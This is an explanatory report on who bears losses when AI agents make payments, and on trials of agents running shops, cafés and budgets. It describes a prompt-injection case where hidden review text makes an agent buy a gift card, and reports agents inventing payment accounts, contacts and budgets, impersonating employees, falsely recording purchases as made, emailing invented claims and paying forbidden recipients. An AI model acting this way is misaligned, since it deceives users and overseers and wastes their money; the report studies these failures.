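UK and EU law also regulates how a payer confirms a payment. Strong customer authentication requires at least two independent factors from three categories: something the customer knows, something she has, and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the authentication must also be linked to the specific amount and payee. An agent can prepare an order for the customer to confirm on her phone, but it can't properly provide her fingerprint for her. If a provider wants its agent to pay overnight without waking her,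 the payment has to fit an exemption. EU rules exempt online payments of up to €30, subject to cumulative limits, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee.

### A stolen credential

If malicious code on the agent's machine copies a credit card number and a thief shops with it, a US cardholder should owe nothing, because the thief had no authority to use the card. If the thief instead takes money with a stolen bank password, Regulation E should entitle the customer to a refund, minus a limited share of the loss. Under the regulation's official commentary, carelessness such as writing a PIN on a card doesn't increase that share. By the same reasoning, typing a password into a chat with an agent shouldn't increase it either.

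The theft can be harder to recognize if the thief works through the agent's browser, because the bank may see the same cloud computer that the customer used legitimately the week before. US law requires the bank to prove that she authorized the transfer, but she may need the agent's logs to rebut the bank's evidence. She should report the theft at once and tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission, because Regulation E's exception for people with shared access remains until she does.

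A UK customer who shares her password risks more. The 2017 regulations require her to take reasonable steps to keep her security details safe, and a bank could argue that giving them to an agent was gross negligence. The bank would have to prove this, and it normally bears the loss anyway if it failed to require strong authentication when it should have.

### An injected purchase

An injection is harder to classify because the attacker doesn't need to obtain the credential. Suppose hidden text in a review causes an agent to buy a $400 gift card and send the code to a stranger. The customer didn't want the purchase, but software she had authorized to use her credit card made it.

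The card issuer might argue that the agent had apparent authority to use the card. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had given a pilot a card to buy fuel for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 for other flights. The appeals court held that the company had to pay because, by giving him the card, it had made him appear authorized to the sellers. The customer could answer that the attacker really used the card, and that she had given the attacker no authority of any kind.

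Regulation E leaves a similar gap. Its commentary makes a customer fully liable when someone she gave access to goes beyond her instructions, unless she has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. However, a transfer is unauthorized if a criminal obtained the means of access from her by fraud. In a prompt injection, the agent keeps the password but uses it for the criminal, so neither rule clearly applies. A customer who wants a refund should therefore report that a third party manipulated the agent, and save the page or message used to do it.

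Businesses have less protection than consumers because Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. If the office manager's agent pays a fake supplier from the company's bank account, state commercial law and the company's contract with the bank determine who bears the loss.

The UK does more for victims who send the money themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, small charities and the smallest businesses for certain bank transfers that fraudsters trick them into making, up to £85,000 per claim and with some exceptions. The scheme doesn't cover card payments. If the fake supplier had fooled the office manager, a very small firm could often recover the payment. But the scheme's rules describe deceived customers, so a bank might contest a claim in which only the agent was deceived.

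### A misunderstood instruction

The traveller who said "Buy the cheaper flight" and got the wrong day has the weakest claim under payment law, because no thief was involved and the agent had permission to buy a ticket. Kiplinger compares this to lending someone a credit card, where the bank treats even a bad choice by the borrower as an authorized purchase. KSL reports that several large banks are giving consumers the same warning. US law on electronic signatures also recognizes contracts made by software, if the software's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

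The traveller could still argue that he gave the agent permission to buy only a particular ticket. If he set a limit of $200 and it spent $900, it plainly exceeded its authority. But he can be responsible for more than he allowed, under either the apparent authority that comes with a credit card or Regulation E's exception for shared access.

He may do better with the seller's cancellation rights. US rules require airlines to let passengers cancel without penalty, or hold a fare, for 24 hours if they book directly at least seven days before departure, so they won't help with a flight this weekend. Buyers in the UK and EU can return most goods they order online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. This right doesn't cover flights. It would let a customer return an incompatible printer cartridge without proving whose mistake it was, though she might have to pay the postage. US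 federal law gives online buyers no general right of this kind.

### A merchant that does not deliver

Using an agent has the least effect on who bears a loss when the shop is at fault. If a US customer pays by credit card and the cartridge never arrives, Regulation Z lets her dispute the charge even though she authorized it. She normally has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The rule covers goods that a seller fails to deliver to the consumer or her "designee", so it shouldn't matter that an agent placed the order.

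Her case is weaker if the agent gave the wrong address. A shop that delivered to the address on the order has probably done what it agreed to do, even if an attacker planted that address in the agent's memory. She could also miss the deadline if the agent files the receipts and she rarely looks at her statements.

A buyer's protection also depends on how she pays. With a debit card, she relies mainly on the card network's dispute process and the shop's promises, and with a stablecoin she has no card issuer to ask. A UK customer who pays by credit card can use section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which makes the issuer jointly liable for a seller's breach of contract. But the claim depends on the relationship between the lender, the buyer and the seller, which an intermediary such as a wallet may break.

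### Extra cover, and terms that take it away

A card company can promise more than the law requires. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider currently offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. This protection would be most valuable when an agent misunderstands an instruction, because the law gives the customer little help in that case. The protection is contractual, so a customer needs to check which agents and purchases qualify and what proof of the original instruction she would have to supply.

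A user who pays through ChatGPT Wallet can take a dispute to her own card company. If she pays with a virtual card from Link, she may have to go to Link first, because the shop never charged her own card. Link's purchase protection applies only as its terms for that payment method allow. Protection against an item never arriving might not cover an item that arrives as described but that the agent bought by mistake.

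By contrast, Wells Fargo and Citi say that customers who let an agent use their accounts accept responsibility for its mistakes, according to The Blaze. Such terms can't override the federal limits, because consumers can't sign away their rights under the law behind Regulation E. If a thief makes an unauthorized transfer, the bank still has to refund it. The terms have more effect when the agent itself makes a mistake, since the law may already treat that payment as authorized. A bank may also cite them after a prompt injection, where the customer's legal position is less certain.

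### What a signed mandate would prove

In most disputes about agents, nobody has a reliable record of the request. The bank has a record of the amount and the payee, the shop has the order, and the AI company has the conversation. A mandate is a signed statement of what the user allowed, and either side could use it as evidence. If the runner signed a limit of $120 for shoes and then denied wanting any, the bank could produce the mandate to show that she had authorized the $104 pair. If the agent had spent $180, she could use it to show that the agent went beyond her permission.

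That still would not decide who pays. If the shop never saw the $120 limit, the issuer could argue that the agent had apparent authority for the $180 purchase. If a malicious review steered the agent to a bad pair for $118, the mandate would support the bank's case even though the runner was the victim of an attack. If the AI company signed for her, she could still argue that she had not consented.

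Under the UK's 2017 payment regulations, a bank's record that someone used a payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment. A mandate contains more detail than a login record, but a court or ombudsman could still ask what appeared on the customer's screen and whether someone else had approved the mandate.

Card networks could settle some of these questions through their own rules. For many online purchases, liability for fraud already generally moves from the shop to the issuer when the issuer verifies the cardholder during checkout. A similar rule could protect a shop that checked a valid mandate and make a shop that ignored the mandate's limit bear the loss. AP2 does not contain such a rule. If the networks adopted one, it would divide losses among the companies without reducing the customer's legal rights.

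## What happened when agents were given computers, accounts and money

Since 2025, several organizations have let agents run shops, email accounts and budgets for weeks or months and have published the results. The losses they describe often came from agents charging too little or buying things nobody needed, and few involved theft.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt on Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Claudius could also search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

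Claudius had less control over money than a shopkeeper normally has. Its email tool could not send real emails, so its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, the AI safety company that ran the trial with Anthropic. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model, and its staff restocked the shelves. According to the prompt Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0 and should not order far more than the machine could hold.

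The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, other employees then asked for cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online in the US.

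Customers talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. When one customer pointed out that nearly everyone who used the shop qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to a made-up account on the payment app Venmo.

The agent's behaviour could also change abruptly during a long run. One night, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal later that day. Anthropic does not know what triggered this, but notes that parts of the set-up, including the email tool, were deceptive.

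### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a longer run, first with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then with Sonnet 4.5. The vending business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also create payment links to collect money before ordering. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple requirement that Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became realistic.

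Anthropic still did not let Claudius pay for anything itself, so that it would always check with a person before buying. Claudius therefore got its better results with a person checking every purchase.

Financial decisions needed the approval of a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price. Anthropic suspects the business made money in spite of Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour tended to make the same mistakes as the shopkeeper. A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing, was more useful, probably because its job was separate.

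Some of the remaining failures concerned the agents' authority. An employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price in January was higher, the shop would pay the employee the difference, which would be $260 if the price doubled. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A limit on a payment card would not have prevented the deal, because no money moved when the agents made the promise. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

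It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also changed the tools, prompts and number of agents over the same period. It acknowledges, too, that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic also lent the system to Wall Street Journal reporters, who were less friendly than its employees and got more out of it. They persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

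### A store and a café in 2026

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store* reports that Luna received a $100,000 budget, a credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna hired two employees after phone interviews, and found and paid painters. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed them as merchandise. The shop closed for three days because Luna had not scheduled anyone to work, and it lost $13,000 in its first weeks.

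A new shop often loses money at first, so this figure alone doesn't show that Luna managed it badly. The founders thought a profit within three months was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. They also plan to replace Luna's model as better ones appear, which will make it hard to attribute a later profit or loss to any one model.

An agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April. Andon Labs gave it more than $21,000, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*, and much of that went on setting up the café. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that by early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of the budget left.

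At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the AI agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these examples from Andon Labs' own account. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. This could have caused legal trouble for the employees, who had not written the emails.

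Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says these businesses have no human decision-makers. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his claim but adds that Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff still approve Luna's significant purchases. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of a policy it had written, and that people prompted, reviewed and carried out its decision to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

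Lichtenberg also describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and tried to get it to make mistakes. It refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that claimed official approval, the kind of trick that had often worked on Claudius. But with dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

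The false records show the risk of relying on an agent's own account of its spending. The card issuer's list of charges would have made it clear at once that Vendo had not bought the items.

### Agents with their own computers in the AI Village

Agents in the AI Village have less money than agents that run a shop, but more freedom to use the internet. Each has its own Linux computer, a Google account with email and documents, and a group chat with the others. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek that worked on 16 goals between April and December. They ran for two hours each weekday at first, and later for four.

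The agents raised about $2,000 for charity while people could advise them in the chat. Without that help, they sold about $200 of merchandise from online shops they had set up. Claude Opus 4 made the largest profit, $126. These are small sums, and some buyers were probably following the project, since Tekofsky notes that viewers often served as customers.

The agents did more harm with email than with money. Claude agents tried to send about 300 messages promoting a benefits screening tool and a game, and most contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up many of the addresses. Afterwards, the organizers prompted the agents not to send unsolicited messages. Like a spending limit in a prompt, this instruction works only if the agents follow it.

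One agent's false claim could also mislead the others. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed it, and together they wasted more than eight hours on a list that did not exist. At other times o3 invented a budget. Because an agent can be wrong about how much money it has, it should not be responsible for tracking its own spending.

Tekofsky's team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception and found 64 cases (about 0.06%) in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did. But the search could find only falsehoods that an agent had announced in its reasoning. Most of the false statements in the report showed no sign of intent to deceive.

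Newer models did better. GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of abandoning its task for spreadsheets, and Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Sonnet 3.7. However, the project ran only one copy of each model, and each copy kept its memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not list a product for most of two weeks because it kept misclicking, and it recorded each misclick as a fault in the website. A copy without those memories might have behaved differently. Tekofsky therefore presents the results as proof that certain behaviours can happen, not as a measurement of how often they do.

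### Controlled studies of what agents choose

Two studies from 2025 used simulated markets to examine questions that researchers can't test in a live shop, like what an agent would have bought if the offers had arrived in a different order.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built an open-source simulation in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The main experiments used 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, such as restaurants and home-improvement contractors. The researchers scored the market by how well the purchases met the customers' needs, minus the price paid.

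With ideal search results, the best models came close to the highest possible score. Their choices got worse as the market grew, and every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. As a result, replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. An agent with this habit could stay within a $40 limit on every purchase and still regularly buy the wrong thing. Businesses would also have a reason to compete on reply speed instead of quality.

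*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock online shop. The researchers randomly changed each product's position on the page, price, rating, number of reviews and labels to measure the effect of each. Models preferred products in certain positions, but the positions varied by model. They tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to choose those the shop endorsed. When a seller used another AI model to make small changes to a product description, the product's share of sales could rise substantially.

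Allouah and colleagues later tested newer models, which did better on simple tasks with one clearly best product but still preferred products in certain positions. Updating a model could also greatly change which products it chose. A company would therefore need to retest its purchasing agent after each model update, even if the prompt and budget stay the same.

Neither study used real money, and the Microsoft experiments predate the models released in 2026. But researchers can repeat both studies with a new model and compare the results directly.

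### Consumers in the autumn of 2026

Shoppers who tried Muse had a different problem from the shopkeepers. The agent often chose something reasonable and then couldn't buy it.

The most detailed test is Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026). Between 9 and 20 November, Reuters gave Muse $200 to buy presents for five fictional relatives, with delivery by 23 November. Muse asked for approval before each purchase, bought five items and stayed within the budget. Two items arrived on time, two arrived a day late, and one had not arrived when Reuters published its article a week after the deadline.

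Muse also reached a dead end 11 times while trying to complete a purchase. It failed three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from Ulta, one of Meta's partners, and bought one from Sephora instead. Ulta said automated protections on its site had blocked some of the requests, while Meta said it was inaccurate to claim that Ulta was blocking Muse. Muse offered T-shirts and a toy from Kohl's that it could not buy, because Kohl's does not accept purchases by outside agents. Walmart required the shopper to sign in, and Amazon blocks Muse altogether.

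Some of the choices were also poor. Muse set itself a limit of $60 for athletic shoes and suggested only one brand, Skechers. It offered Nike and Adidas only after the tester raised the limit, though both brands sell many shoes for less than $60. It then bought a pair of Nikes for $68. The total still came to less than $200, so checking it against the budget would not have shown that the search had been too narrow.

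Earlier reviews fit this pattern. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* describes three errands that all went badly at launch in September. The reviewer blamed a failed checkout and the work of supplying logins and connecting apps, not the model's reasoning. In Mint's *I tried Meta’s Muse AI agent*, the reviewer logged in to a complicated childcare website, and Muse then booked sitters for four dates while she made lunch. But when she asked about a referral offer at her gym, it reported one from a different gym across the country.

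An agent can also lose access to a site between one test and the next. TechRadar's *I tried Meta’s new Muse AI agent* reports that Muse asked for an Amazon login to buy shorts, and that delegating the purchase was pleasant. Amazon later blocked Muse, so someone who followed that review in November would have got a different result with the same product.

Few US shoppers buy through agents so far. Reuters cites a Salesforce report that 8% of US shoppers use agents for purchases, and a Global Payments report that 39% of shoppers in China have made purchases with them. The figures come from different companies and may not measure the same thing, so the gap between the countries is uncertain. Both figures count shoppers rather than sales, and someone who has used an agent once may buy almost everything else in the usual way.

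Larger figures often include more than purchases made by agents. Salesforce expected suggestions from AI tools to influence $75.8 billion of sales in the week up to Cyber Monday, but that includes sales to people who asked for an idea and then bought the product themselves. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 25% of Muse's weekly users use it for shopping, according to Reuters. Shopping can mean comparing prices, so this doesn't show how many of them let Muse pay. Meta also has an interest in reporting a high number, as does Salesforce, which sells software to retailers.

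### Which failures a limit could have stopped

These trials showed at least three kinds of failure: bad judgement by the model, missing access, and controls that failed to stop a mistake. Many cases involved more than one.

| What happened | Main cause | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius sold metal cubes below cost | Judgement, and freedom to set any price | A minimum price in the checkout software |
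| Claudius sent customers to an invented Venmo account | Judgement, with nothing to catch the error | A fixed payment link |
| Seymour Cash approved most requests for leniency | A weak control, since the supervisor was the same model | A cap on refunds in software, or a person's approval |
| Mona ordered eggs for a kitchen with no stove | Judgement | A check by the kitchen staff before the order |
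| AI Village agents emailed invented claims | Judgement, and permission to write to anyone | Approval before the first message to a stranger |
| Muse could not buy from Kohl's | Missing access | Kohl's agreement to accept agents |

Lower spending limits would have helped little in most of these cases. A $50 cap on each order would probably have allowed the eggs, and it would not have affected the price of the cubes, the refunds or the emails. Rules about prices, recipients and who must approve an action might have helped.

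An agent can make a bad purchase, like the eggs, without breaching a limit. A breach occurs when the agent spends more than its owner allowed or pays someone it was not allowed to pay. Anthropic's reports and Reuters' test don't describe any agent that spent past a limit, but these trials hardly tested whether one would, because Claudius ordered through Andon Labs in the first phase and had no way to pay in the second, while Reuters approved each of Muse's purchases. Tests designed to provoke a breach give better evidence. In one, APort Vault, several models paid forbidden recipients when no outside program checked the transfers.

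A newer live trial comes closer to combining the two. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a vending business in New York, again with Andon Labs. Spending caps are enforced outside the model, and a person approves bank transfers. If the agent reaches a cap, the refusal will at least be on record. But human review can also hide the agent's weaknesses unless the organizers publish how many requests the reviewer refused or corrected.

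Simulations don't rely on human help and can run for longer. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent manages vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 39,920 in cash and paying rent, wages and fines for expired goods. Researchers can test every model under the same conditions, which they can't do in a real café. But simulated customers do only what their designers thought of, and Anthropic ran its shop partly because real customers do many other things.

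So far, most of the long trials with real money have come from Andon Labs and its partners, who build the systems, choose which stories to publish and benefit from the attention. They have been open about embarrassing mistakes, which makes their reports more credible, but readers can't work out an error rate from anecdotes. A full record of an agent's orders, including how many a person had to stop or correct, would be more useful to anyone deciding how much to entrust to it.
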